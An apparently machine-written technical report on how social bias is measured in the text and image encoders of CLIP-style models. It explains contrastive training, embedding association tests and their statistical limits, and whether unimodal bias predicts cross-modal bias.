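# Bias in the text and image encoders of CLIP-style models, and whether it carries into their joint space

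## How dual-encoder models work and what carry-over could mean

A dual-encoder model has two neural networks, one for images and one for texts. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that images and texts can be compared directly. The vector for a photo of a dog should be close to the vector for the words "a photo of a dog" and far from the vector for "a photo of a bridge". The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Google's SigLIP models are also dual encoders. Encoders of this type are used in image search, image classification and image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

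CLIP-style models learn from images and captions on the web, including the web's associations between social groups and good or bad qualities. Researchers can look for these associations in the text encoder, in the image encoder, or in the scores that compare images with texts. Whether a bias in one encoder carries over into the scores depends on how the two encoders are connected.

### From a picture and a caption to one number

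An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts a picture into patches, processes them together and returns one vector $f$ of length $d_i$. The text encoder, also a transformer, splits a caption into word pieces and returns its internal state at the end-of-text marker as a vector $g$ of length $d_t$. The two vectors may have different lengths, and their coordinates have no common meaning, so they cannot yet be compared.

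A last step in each network fixes this. CLIP multiplies the image vector by a matrix $W_i$ and the text vector by another matrix $W_t$, and both products have the same length $d$. This step is the linear projection, and the $d$-dimensional space in which the products live is the joint space. The model then scores a picture against a caption by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two projected vectors:

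$$s(f,g)=\frac{(W_i f)\cdot(W_t g)}{\lVert W_i f\rVert\,\lVert W_t g\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the lengths of the vectors. As Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) point out in *IsoCLIP*, its numerator equals $f^\top (W_i^\top W_t)\, g$, so image and text features interact only through the product of the two projection matrices. Similarity between two images uses a different product, $W_i^\top W_i$. An audit that compares images with each other can use either the projected vectors or the raw vectors $f$ from before the projection. These can give different results, so the audit should state which it used.

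### What the training loss rewards

Training determines what the similarity scores mean. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs and trained CLIP on them in batches of 32,768. For each batch, the model computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Training reduces a quantity called the contrastive loss, which is low when each image scores highest with its own caption and each caption with its own image.

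Three pairs are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a batch holds a photo of a woman in scrubs, a photo of a man under a car and a photo of a bridge, each with its caption, and a half-trained model produces these (invented) similarities:

| | "a nurse on the ward" | "a mechanic at work" | "a steel bridge at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the nurse | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the mechanic | 0.12 | **0.28** | 0.14 |
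| Photo of the bridge | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.25** |

The loss first divides every entry by a temperature $\tau$, a number that the model learns along with its other weights. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, which multiplies the scores by about 14, and capped the multiplier at 100. With a multiplier of 10, the nurse photo's row becomes 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The softmax function turns the row into probabilities by exponentiating each entry and dividing by the sum:

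$$\frac{e^{3.0}}{e^{3.0}+e^{1.5}+e^{1.0}} = 0.736$$

The penalty for that row is $-\ln 0.736$, or 0.31. The mechanic's row costs 0.37. The bridge photo sits rather close to the mechanic's caption, so its own caption gets a probability of only 0.547 and its row costs 0.60. The same sums down the columns, where each caption has to pick out its photo, cost 0.26, 0.54 and 0.44. The loss is the average of all six penalties, 0.42. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, it is

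$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Training then adjusts both networks to raise the values on the table's diagonal relative to the rest. The nurse photo moves toward the nurse caption and away from the other two. The model can learn a stereotype in the same way. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, pictures of women move toward the word "nurse", even though no caption states the connection.

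SigLIP, introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each cell of the table. The correct answer is a match on the diagonal and no match everywhere else. The input to the loss is still the same nine numbers.

Three images and three captions make fifteen pairs of vectors, but the loss uses only the nine that join an image to a caption. It leaves out the three image-image pairs and the three text-text pairs, so nothing in it directly rewards the model for placing two photos of nurses together, or for keeping the captions "nurse" and "mechanic" apart. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross the Gap* that, as a result, two captions that express the same idea can be equally similar to one photo but far from each other. If each has a cosine of 0.30 with the photo,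 their cosine with each other can be anywhere between −0.82 and 1. Magistri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient of the loss. One part of the gradient pulls an image toward its caption. The other part, which contains $W_i^\top W_i$, only keeps the image's own vector at unit length, even though that same matrix determines how any two projected images compare.

How much this matters is disputed. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) argue that the freedom disappears once there are enough captions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, an image's similarities to $d$ independent captions give $d$ linear equations, which determine the image's vector. Once every image vector is determined, so is every image-image similarity. This argument assumes that the caption vectors are known and stationary, which they are not during training.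 Herzog and Wang acknowledge this and give a second derivation without the assumption.

The experiments are harder to reconcile. Mistretta and colleagues converted image queries into text-like vectors before searching a set of images, which improved retrieval over plain image-to-image comparison. Between them, this conversion and the reverse one for text queries helped on more than fifteen datasets, which suggests that the image-image scores were the weak point. Herzog and Wang attribute the gain to the conversion itself, which reduces a picture to something like a single word and so discards background detail. They also tested models trained only on images. On a simple set of cat and dog photos, image-to-image retrieval scored 87.1 with CLIP and 81.8 with DINOv2, one of the image-only models, so the weak scores are not peculiar to caption-trained models.

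If Herzog and Wang are right, a text-only or image-only bias score reflects a real property of the model rather than an accident of untrained geometry. But their result uses each image's separate similarities to as many independent captions as the joint space has dimensions. That is a small share of the training captions, though it is far more information than a bias test reports. The test averages over a limited list of words and returns a single score, which does not determine where the image vectors lie. A model could therefore show little bias when images are compared with one word list but considerable bias when they are compared with each other, so an auditor would need to measure both.

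Some current models train on more than image-text similarity. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds a captioning task and, for the last fifth of training, two image-only losses. One trains the encoder to give a crop of a picture a representation like that of the whole picture, and the other trains it to fill in masked patches. Both compare a picture only with versions of itself, so here too no term in the loss sets how close the representations of two social groups should be.

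### One stereotype at three levels

*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang et al., 2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group compared with another, usually in a way that people consider unfair. This report uses a narrower definition that can be measured in a vector space, in which a model is biased when its vectors for one social group are systematically closer to some attribute than its vectors for another group are. The attribute is often valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant people rate a word or picture. This definition covers differences in association, but not whether those differences harm anyone.

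Tests for a religious stereotype show the three places where such a difference can appear. In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) compared Muslims with Christians in one CLIP model, using 250 Flickr photos for each religion and short phrases such as "This is a Muslim person". The test's targets are Muslims and Christians, and its attributes are pleasant and unpleasant. The score is an effect size, a difference in association divided by its standard deviation. Zero means no difference, and a positive score here means that the model associates Muslims more strongly with the unpleasant side than it does Christians.

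| Level | Groups shown as | Pleasant and unpleasant shown as | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | phrases | words | 1.48 |
| Image only | photos | pictures (babies and butterflies; prison and injury) | 1.61 |
| Image against text | photos | words | 1.72 |

The text-only and image-only rows measure unimodal bias, because every vector in them comes from a single encoder. The last row measures cross-modal bias. A cross-modal test can also be reversed, with phrases for the groups and pictures for the attributes.

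The levels agree for this stereotype, but they don't always. When Janghorbani and de Melo compared Mexicans with Arabs in the same model, the text encoder put Mexicans slightly nearer the unpleasant words (0.24), while the image encoder put Arabs nearer the unpleasant pictures (−0.92). The cross-modal score was −0.32, in the same direction as the image encoder's. The text tests used only about twenty phrases per group, so a score as small as 0.24 may mean little, but the example still shows that one level can't stand in for another.

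### Two questions and three claims

When Lee and colleagues wrote their survey, researchers mostly tested vision-language models at the cross-modal level. In section 4.5.1, on future directions, Lee and colleagues note that each network in a dual encoder can also be tested by itself. They ask whether social bias can be seen in the unimodal spaces of these models, and how unimodal bias affects the overall level of bias in the multimodal space. The religion scores already show that social bias can be seen in the unimodal spaces of one CLIP model. The second question is harder to answer, partly because the words "carry-over" and "propagation" are used for three different claims.

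One possible meaning of carry-over is inheritance. Many vision-language models start from a network already trained on text alone or images alone, and that network may bring its biases along. Lee and colleagues assert that bias from this unimodal stage is "carried forward". The claim does not apply to the original CLIP, because Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch, but it does apply to models built on a pretrained part. The clearest case is LiT (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which keeps a pretrained image encoder frozen while a text encoder learns to match it. Testing the claim requires measuring an encoder's bias before and after contrastive training. The survey reports one roughly similar comparison, between the text model BERT and its vision-language relative VL-BERT, whose associations had shifted toward men. However, VL-BERT mixes words and images inside a single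 network, and the survey notes that other differences between the two models could explain the shift.

Another claim is that a finished model's unimodal scores predict its cross-modal scores, or cause them, wherever its biases came from. Prediction needs only a correlation across groups, stereotypes or models, and that can arise without either score driving the other, since the same image-caption pairs train both encoders. There is good evidence that training data is such a common source of bias. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models and found that the training dataset predicted bias better than model size or architecture did. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) traced the link in more detail, using a public dataset of 400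 million image-caption pairs. For each of some 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they worked out how often pictures with that word in the caption showed women rather than men. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on the data placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight-line fit from the first quantity explained between 57 and 71 percent of the variation in the second, depending on the test pictures. If a text-only score also reflects who appears in the data, it will track the cross-modal score even if it plays no part in producing it.

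A cross-modal score is computed only from the outputs of the two encoders, so the encoders cause it in a trivial sense. The open question is whether the association that a text-only or image-only test detects is the one that affects the joint score. To find out, researchers have to change that association in one encoder, leave the other encoder unchanged and measure the joint score again.

The remaining claim is that bias in the joint space reaches search results and applications. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) use "propagation" in this sense in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, to mean a directional flow from a model's representations to task outcomes. They report an average correlation of 0.83 between the two, and acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causality. In their worked example, the starting score compares photos of faces with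 pleasant and unpleasant words, so it is already cross-modal. Even a perfect correlation between that score and task outcomes would not show whether bias measured in either encoder alone is related to the joint score. Only the claims about inheritance from pretraining and the link between scores within a finished model bear on whether bias in the encoders carries into their joint space.

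## The association test used at every level

To test whether unimodal bias predicts cross-modal bias, an auditor needs one score that works the same way for text with text, image with image, and image with text. The usual choice is the embedding association test, which uses only cosine similarities between vectors, so its formula is the same whichever encoder produced the vectors. The test is adapted from one in psychology, which is also the source of its vocabulary and standard word lists.

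### From reaction times to cosines

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. Participants pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, then flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. People respond faster when a pairing matches an association they already have, so the difference in response times is used to measure bias. With 32 participants, the effect size for flowers against insects was 1.35.

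Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which replaces response times with cosine similarities between word vectors. They used GloVe, a public set of 2.2 million word vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text, and took their word lists from the psychological studies. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer to career words than female names were (1.81). They reproduced every IAT result they tried in GloVe. *Science* published the method in 2017.

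The human and machine effect sizes measure different things. As Caliskan and colleagues point out, the "subjects" in their version are words. The human score reflects variation among people, while the vector score reflects variation among the words on a list. Only the signs of the two scores are comparable, so the 1.50 does not mean that GloVe associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than people do.

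Later researchers applied the same formulas to other inputs. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, used image vectors, and Janghorbani and de Melo used CLIP's vectors, both within each encoder and across the two.

### The calculation

The test needs four sets of vectors: two target sets $X$ and $Y$, such as photos of Christians and photos of Muslims, and two attribute sets $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target item $w$, the test computes an association, which is the item's average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

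$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose a photo in group $X$ has cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 with two pleasant words, and 0.19 and 0.17 with two unpleasant words. Its association is the difference between the two means, 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06. This is positive, so the photo is closer on average to the pleasant words.

The effect size $d$ compares the two groups. Write $m_X$ and $m_Y$ for the average association in each group, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the associations of all the items together. Then

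$$d=\frac{m_X-m_Y}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the two photos in $X$ have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and the two in $Y$ have 0.01 and −0.01. The group means are 0.05 and 0, so the difference is 0.05. The four values have a mean of 0.025, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.0029. Dividing that sum by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.0269. Dividing the difference in means by this gives a $d$ of 1.86. Dividing the sum by three instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.0311, and a $d$ of 1.61. The published formula doesn't specify which to use. The choice hardly matters with fifty items, but with only a handful an audit has to state which version it used.

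The p-value comes from a permutation test. If group membership made no difference to the associations, then any other division of the four photos into two pairs would be as likely to produce a large gap as the real one. The test statistic is the sum of the associations in the first group minus the sum in the second. There are only six ways to form the pairs:

| Associations placed in the first group | Test statistic |
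|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.04 (the real groups) | 0.10 |
| 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 and −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.04 and −0.01 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | −0.10 |

The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real split's. Only the real split reaches 0.10, so $p$ is 1/6, or about 0.17. Two groups of two items can't give a smaller p-value, however large the bias, because that share always includes the real split.

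Caliskan and colleagues wrote the formula with a strict "greater than", as did Steed and Caliskan. Read literally, the formula leaves out the real split and gives a p-value of zero here. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, describe the same error in genetics software and give the correction. If $b$ of the $m$ other splits reach the real statistic, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$, which here is $(0+1)/(5+1) = 1/6$. The correction also matters for large sets, where software draws a random sample of splits because there are too many to test. For example, 50 items can be split into two groups of 25 in more than 100 trillion ways. If none of 10,000 sampled splits reaches the real statistic, the p-value to report is about 0.0001.

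The test is also one-sided. A strong bias in the direction opposite to the auditor's hypothesis gives a p-value near 1, which could be mistaken for a lack of bias. An auditor with no prior hypothesis should count large statistics of either sign, which doubles the smallest possible p-value in the example to 1/3.

### The single-category variant

The effect size $d$ is relative, so it would still be 1.86 if every association in the example rose by 0.10, even though all four photos would then be clearly closer to the pleasant words. We therefore cannot tell from $d$ alone whether one group is close to the pleasant words, the other is close to the unpleasant words, or both are on the same side by different amounts.

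A variant for a single item or category removes the comparison group. It takes the association of one item and divides it by the standard deviation of that item's cosines with all the attributes:

$$d_1(w)=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname*{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

For the photo with cosines of 0.25, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.17, the association is 0.06, the population standard deviation is 0.0316 and the score is 1.90. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.86 because its denominator measures variation among the attribute words rather than among the group's photos.

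Caliskan and colleagues introduced the single-category test, which later work calls SC-EAT, as the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. They scored 50 occupation words by how much closer each was to female than to male terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in United States labour statistics. The test can be run in either direction in a dual-encoder model. In their study of how bias propagates to retrieval, Ghate and colleagues used two versions. The valence-based version scores social groups on pleasantness, and the group-based version scores high-valence and low-valence items on their closeness to groups.

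### What a large d means

If every association in the worked example were divided by ten, the values would be 0.006, 0.004, 0.001 and −0.001. The difference of means would fall to 0.005, but the standard deviation would fall by the same factor, so $d$ would still be 1.86. A model whose cosines barely distinguish the groups can therefore get the same score as one that separates them widely.

A larger difference in means can also come with a smaller $d$. Suppose group $X$ has associations of 0.20 and 0.00 and group $Y$ has 0.05 and −0.05. The difference of means is 0.10, twice that of the original example, yet $d$ drops to 1.07 because the associations vary more within each group. $d$ measures how consistently the items of one group score above the items of the other. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the difference between the group means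 does not affect $d$. That is true when all the associations grow or shrink by the same factor, but not when the gap between the means widens and the spread within each group stays the same.

The score also has a ceiling. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the group means and $V$ the average variance inside the groups. With groups of equal size, each group's mean lies $\Delta/2$ from the overall mean, so the variance of all the items together is $V+\Delta^2/4$, and

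$$d=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{V+\Delta^2/4}}$$

Since $V$ cannot be negative, the denominator is at least $|\Delta|/2$, so $d$ lies between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 only when all items in $X$ have the same association and all items in $Y$ share a lower one. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves the same bound another way. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is lower: 1.73 for four items in total and 1.97 for forty.

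Researchers commonly grade $d$ by the conventions for Cohen's $d$, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But Cohen's measure normally divides by the spread within the groups and has no ceiling. The two are close for low scores; for example, 0.8 on the association test's scale corresponds to 0.87 on Cohen's. They diverge quickly near the association test's ceiling, where a small difference in score can mean a considerable difference in how well the model separates two groups. Janghorbani and de Melo's scores for Muslims and Christians, 1.48 in text alone and 1.72 between images and text, correspond to about 2.2 and 3.4.

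Schröder and colleagues found a case in which $d$ ranked two results in the wrong order. They tested job titles for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model, using two selections of stereotypically male and female jobs. The selection whose male and female jobs separated more cleanly had the lower effect size. They also show that $d$ can be zero when every item is biased. This happens if each group contains one item with an association of 0.05 and one with −0.05, because the group means are equal. If all the items have the same association, $d$ is undefined because the standard deviation is zero. They conclude that the test is suited to confirming that a particular bias exists, but not to measuring its size.

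The numerator of $d$ is not a substitute for $d$. Since a cosine is a dot product of unit vectors, $s(w,A,B)$ is the dot product of the item's unit vector with a difference vector, the average unit vector of $A$ minus that of $B$. The largest possible value of $s$ is the length of this difference vector, which varies from model to model. An audit should therefore report $d$, the p-value and the raw difference of means, and should plot the associations of individual items to make cases like the cancelling pairs easy to see.

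### Choices an auditor has to make

Most tests use either valence or a specific stereotype as the attributes. Valence works for any pair of groups, and psychologists have long collected valence ratings for words and pictures. Ghate and colleagues used it for all 26 tests in their study of 131 CLIP models, arguing that valence is strongly associated with social groups in both human cognition and single-modality models. They ordered the groups so that a positive $d$ meant agreement with associations already documented in people. The documented association for gender links women more closely than men to pleasantness, so a positive gender score in their results is a bias in women's favour.

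Testing only for valence can also miss the stereotype that matters. Steed and Caliskan tested iGPT, which learns by predicting the pixels of an image in sequence, with 40 photos of women and 40 of men. The women were closer to pleasant pictures ($d$ = 0.39), while the men were closer to career pictures than to family pictures ($d$ = 0.81).

The two encoders of one model may not share a specific stereotype. According to *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024), the gender-science test gave a large, statistically significant negative score on CLIP's text vectors, but a small, non-significant positive score on its image vectors. Tests for carry-over need to use the same attribute pair at every level, because otherwise a disagreement between levels may only reflect a difference in the attributes tested.

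The number of stimuli (words or pictures) in each set affects which biases the test can detect. With three items per group, there are twenty possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and four per group lower it to 1/70. Steed and Caliskan compared young with old people using six photos of each. In one of their models, $d$ was 0.59, a medium effect by the usual convention, but the p-value was 0.16. In 7 of their 15 tests, they found no significant bias in either model, probably because these tests had few pictures. They warn that a non-significant result is not evidence that a model is unbiased.

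A larger set is likely to give too small a p-value if it includes several pictures of the same thing. Steed and Caliskan gathered about five pictures for each word on the original lists, which gave them 30 to 50 pictures for many of their concepts. Five photos of an orchid probably resemble one another more than photos of five different flowers do, but the permutation test treats them as independent evidence. Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 26 tests and a threshold of 0.05, an unbiased model would on average produce 1.3 significant results by chance.

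Within one encoder, an auditor must also choose whether to read the vectors before or after the linear projection. Earlier work on image models shows that the choice of layer can reverse a result. Steed and Caliskan read iGPT's vectors from about the 20th of its 48 layers, where the features are best for recognising objects, and found thin people closer to pleasantness than overweight people were ($d$ = 1.67). At the final layer, which predicts the next pixel, the score was −0.84, and even the flower-insect test changed sign, from 0.34 to −0.32. But *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports no difference between layers for an object detector, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) concludes that the right layer depends on the model and how it was trained.

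For questions about carry-over, the vectors after the projection are the better choice because the joint score is computed from them alone. Image-text tests have to use these vectors. The vectors before the projection are relevant to an application that uses one encoder by itself and discards the projection. If an audit takes its unimodal scores from before the projection and its cross-modal scores from after it, readers can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the projection or from the change of modality. Reporting the unimodal scores at both points avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

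### Objections and replies

Critics object that the word and picture lists are arbitrary and that the results depend on them. The original work gives good evidence for this. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated their tests on a second set of vectors, word2vec, the same European American and African American names gave a $d$ of 1.24 with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and 0.72 with eight of each. The choice of pictures also affects the result. Steed and Caliskan's gender-science test on iGPT gave 0.44 with one set of photos of men and women, and 0.00 with a set that represented Black and White people equally. For CLIP, *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise concludes that social bias is not uniform and depends on the data used to measure it.

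Defenders of the test reply that the lists are not arbitrary, because psychologists chose them as typical examples and validated them on people. In their 131-model study, Ghate and colleagues replaced the older attribute sets with words and pictures that people had rated for valence. The variance of the effect sizes fell by 34 percent in the text-only tests, but by only 4.8 percent over all tests. Better stimuli evidently remove some noise from the text scores, though most of the variation remains, and some of it reflects real differences between the models. Lower variance also doesn't show that the test measures the intended concept. An auditor can address the dependence on the lists more directly by running several and reporting the range, since a bias that appears with one list but not another is weak evidence about the model.

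The test may also find bias where there is none. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* includes results for a detector with random, untrained weights, which could not have learned any stereotype. Some of its results were still significant, which suggests that the corresponding results for trained models were false positives. Steed and Caliskan shuffled the pictures in the flower-insect test at random 1,000 times and found significant results at the 0.01 level in 1.2 percent of cases, close to the expected rate. Shuffling tests the statistics, while an untrained network shows whether something in the pictures themselves, such as colour or background, separates the groups. An uneven spread of vectors, called anisotropy, can also distort the scores. When Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for it in seven language models in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, more than 30 percent of the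 results gained or lost significance.

A more fundamental objection is that association scores are a poor guide to what a system does. Schröder and colleagues cite several studies of language models that question the usefulness of such scores, one of them titled *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*. *From Global to Local* makes a similar case for CLIP. It compares bias in pretrained CLIP models with bias in systems that caption images and answer questions about them. Developers usually build these systems by adapting a CLIP model to a frozen language model. The study finds that after this training the new representations converge regardless of the starting CLIP model, which weakens any effect of the original bias.

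Caliskan and colleagues provided early evidence linking association scores to discrimination. They tested names from a hiring experiment in which employers offered interviews to applicants with European American names 50 percent more often than to applicants with African American names and equivalent résumés. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with a $d$ of 1.50. This shows that the vectors and the employers favored the same group, but not that software built on the vectors would discriminate. Ghate and colleagues reported stronger evidence in their propagation study, where CLIP's association scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with its retrieval outcomes. Retrieval ranks images by the same cosines that the cross-modal test uses, without further training, whereas captioning systems first learn a new representation. The findings are compatible, and they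 support using the test to predict outcomes only in applications that use the vectors unchanged.

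## Measuring bias in the text encoder alone

Testing a text encoder requires only a list of sentences. The usual method is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They put each word from the older association test's lists into several short sentences that add almost no meaning, such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." The encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and these vectors replace the word vectors in the formulas for $d$ and $p$.

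For a CLIP-type text encoder, the procedure is:

1. Choose two sets of target terms. These can be first names (Adam and Harry against Jamel and Lavar) or group labels ("a white person" against "a Black person").
2. Choose two sets of attribute words, such as 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant ones.
3. Put every target and every attribute into neutral sentences.
4. Encode each sentence, take the vector at the end-of-text marker and multiply it by the projection matrix $W_t$.
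5. Compute each target sentence's association with the attributes, then $d$ and the p-value.

The code that May and colleagues released uses the sample standard deviation and counts the real split along with the sampled ones.

### Choosing the words

Sentence tests can use group labels longer than one word. The older single-word test had to rely on people's names to represent African Americans, for example, because English has no common one-word term for the group. For several tests, May and colleagues built one version with names and another with group labels, and the versions with names produced significant associations more often. The choice therefore affects whether an audit finds bias, so a careful audit includes both.

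Ghate and colleagues took their attribute words from the NRC-VAD lexicon, Saif Mohammad's 2018 list of 20,000 English words rated by people for qualities including valence, or pleasantness. They put each of the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words into six templates, such as "This is the word happy", which gave 150 sentences per set. On average, the two sets of words were equally far from neutral.

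The word list needs checking before use, even though it has human ratings. The pleasant words include "happy", "happily", "happier" and "happiest", so the 25 words express fewer than 25 ideas. They also include "brotherhood", which could pull male terms toward the pleasant side in a gender test. The unpleasant words include "terrorist", which could bring a religious or ethnic stereotype into a test of general valence. An auditor can drop such words and check whether the score changes.

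### What is different about a caption-trained encoder

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are the words and word pieces the model splits a text into. SEAT's short templates fit within this limit, but one of its longer tests, which describes an assistant vice president of sales in 78 words, does not.

Only the end-of-text vector reaches the joint space, so the vectors for individual words affect image-text scores only through it. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, used both kinds of vector to give words a single-category score for pleasantness, then correlated the scores with human valence ratings. In the encoder's top layer, the correlation was 0.80 for the end-of-text vector and 0.72 for the word's own vector, which had its highest correlation, 0.88, in layer 4. An audit that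 takes word vectors from the layer with the highest correlation may therefore describe the network's knowledge well, but it does not measure the vector that the model compares with images.

Finally, CLIP learned from captions, and few captions resemble "Katie is there." Prompts that begin "a photo of a" are closer to how people commonly use the model, and they may give different scores. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* used prompts such as "A photo of a male dancer" and "A photo of a female dancer", with similar sets for age and skin tone. In a two-dimensional plot of the text vectors, the prompts formed two clusters by skin tone, a clearer separation than for gender or age. This is not yet evidence of a stereotype, because the prompts name the skin tone and a good encoder ought to give them different vectors. The plot also does not show whether either cluster lies closer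 to some attribute.

### Projecting words on a valence direction

An alternative to comparing two groups is to give each word a position on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The auditor averages the unit vectors of some positive adjectives to get $\bar a$, averages those of some negative adjectives to get $\bar b$, and scales the difference vector to length one. The projection of a word's unit vector $w$ on this valence direction is

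$$w\cdot\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\lVert \bar a-\bar b\rVert}=\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\lVert \bar a-\bar b\rVert}$$

The numerator on the right is the association from the embedding association test. If a word has an average cosine of 0.72 with the positive adjectives and 0.69 with the negative ones, its association is 0.03. If the difference vector has length 0.30, the projection is 0.10. Within one model, the two measures always rank words in the same order. The projection needs no comparison group, but it has no significance test. Some debiasing methods remove social information from text vectors using directions built in a similar way.

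Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, applied the method to adjectives for culture, wealth and gender in CLIP's text encoder. They wanted to explain an oddity in CLIPScore, which grades a caption by its cosine with the image. They kept each photo the same and changed one adjective in its caption, for instance from "typical" to "African". "African" lowered the score by a median of 7.0 percent, "Asian" by 4.0, "Arab" by 3.8, "Russian" by 3.5 and "Oceanian" by 0.8. "American" raised it by 1.2 percent and "European" by 0.8. Adjectives with lower projections on the valence direction tended to lower the score more, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for single adjectives and 0.78 for phrases such as "African bed".

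The correlation of 0.70 is weaker evidence than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. They report a p-value below 0.01, but with seven adjectives the two-sided p-value is about 0.09. A rank correlation on seven items has to exceed 0.9 to reach a p-value of 0.01. The photos may also look more like American or European scenes than African ones, in which case the images, not the pleasantness of the word, would explain part of the drop.

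The results for wealth and gender are less clear. "Expensive" lowered CLIPScore by 6.2 percent and "cheap" raised it by 2.0 percent. In one passage Agarwal and colleagues place "cheap" slightly above neutral on the valence direction, which would fit its higher score, but in another they list it among the words with negative projections that lower scores. Captions with "male" scored higher than captions with "female", and both scored higher than neutral ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe the gender projections as analogous to the others but publish no figures for them. It would be surprising if pleasantness explained why "male" scored higher than "female", since women are closer than men to pleasant words on the average text-only score in the 131-model study.

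### Comparisons with text-only language models

CLIP's text encoder is a smaller version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict the next word. Comparing the two can therefore show how training on image-caption pairs changes a text network. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP agreed better with human valence ratings than GPT-2 did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.76 in each model's best layer, and 0.72 and 0.33 in their top layers.

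Much of the gap probably comes from the geometry of the vectors. In GPT-2's top layer, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.24 in CLIP. Five of GPT-2's 768 coordinates accounted for more than 97 percent of a vector's length. When nearly all cosines are close to 1, an association test has little to measure. A higher $d$ in CLIP than in a language model could therefore mean a stronger prejudice, or only that cosine similarity works better on CLIP's vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan's experiment cannot separate these explanations because it covers the pleasantness of ordinary words, not social groups.

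Later work has questioned how much of the improvement comes from images. In the thesis *ROBIN, A TYPE OF CAT*, Chen (2025) notes that GPT-2, unlike CLIP, had neither images nor contrastive training. Chen compares five caption-trained text encoders with seven text-only encoders that did have contrastive training, testing whether they recognise that one thing is a type of another, as a robin is a type of bird. The text-only encoders generally did better, although the caption-trained ones were better at telling "robin, bird" from "robin, cat". The earlier comparisons Chen reviews are also mixed. CLIP's text encoder beat GPT-2 on word and sentence similarity but did poorly on general language understanding, and its results against BERT varied with how concrete the words were.

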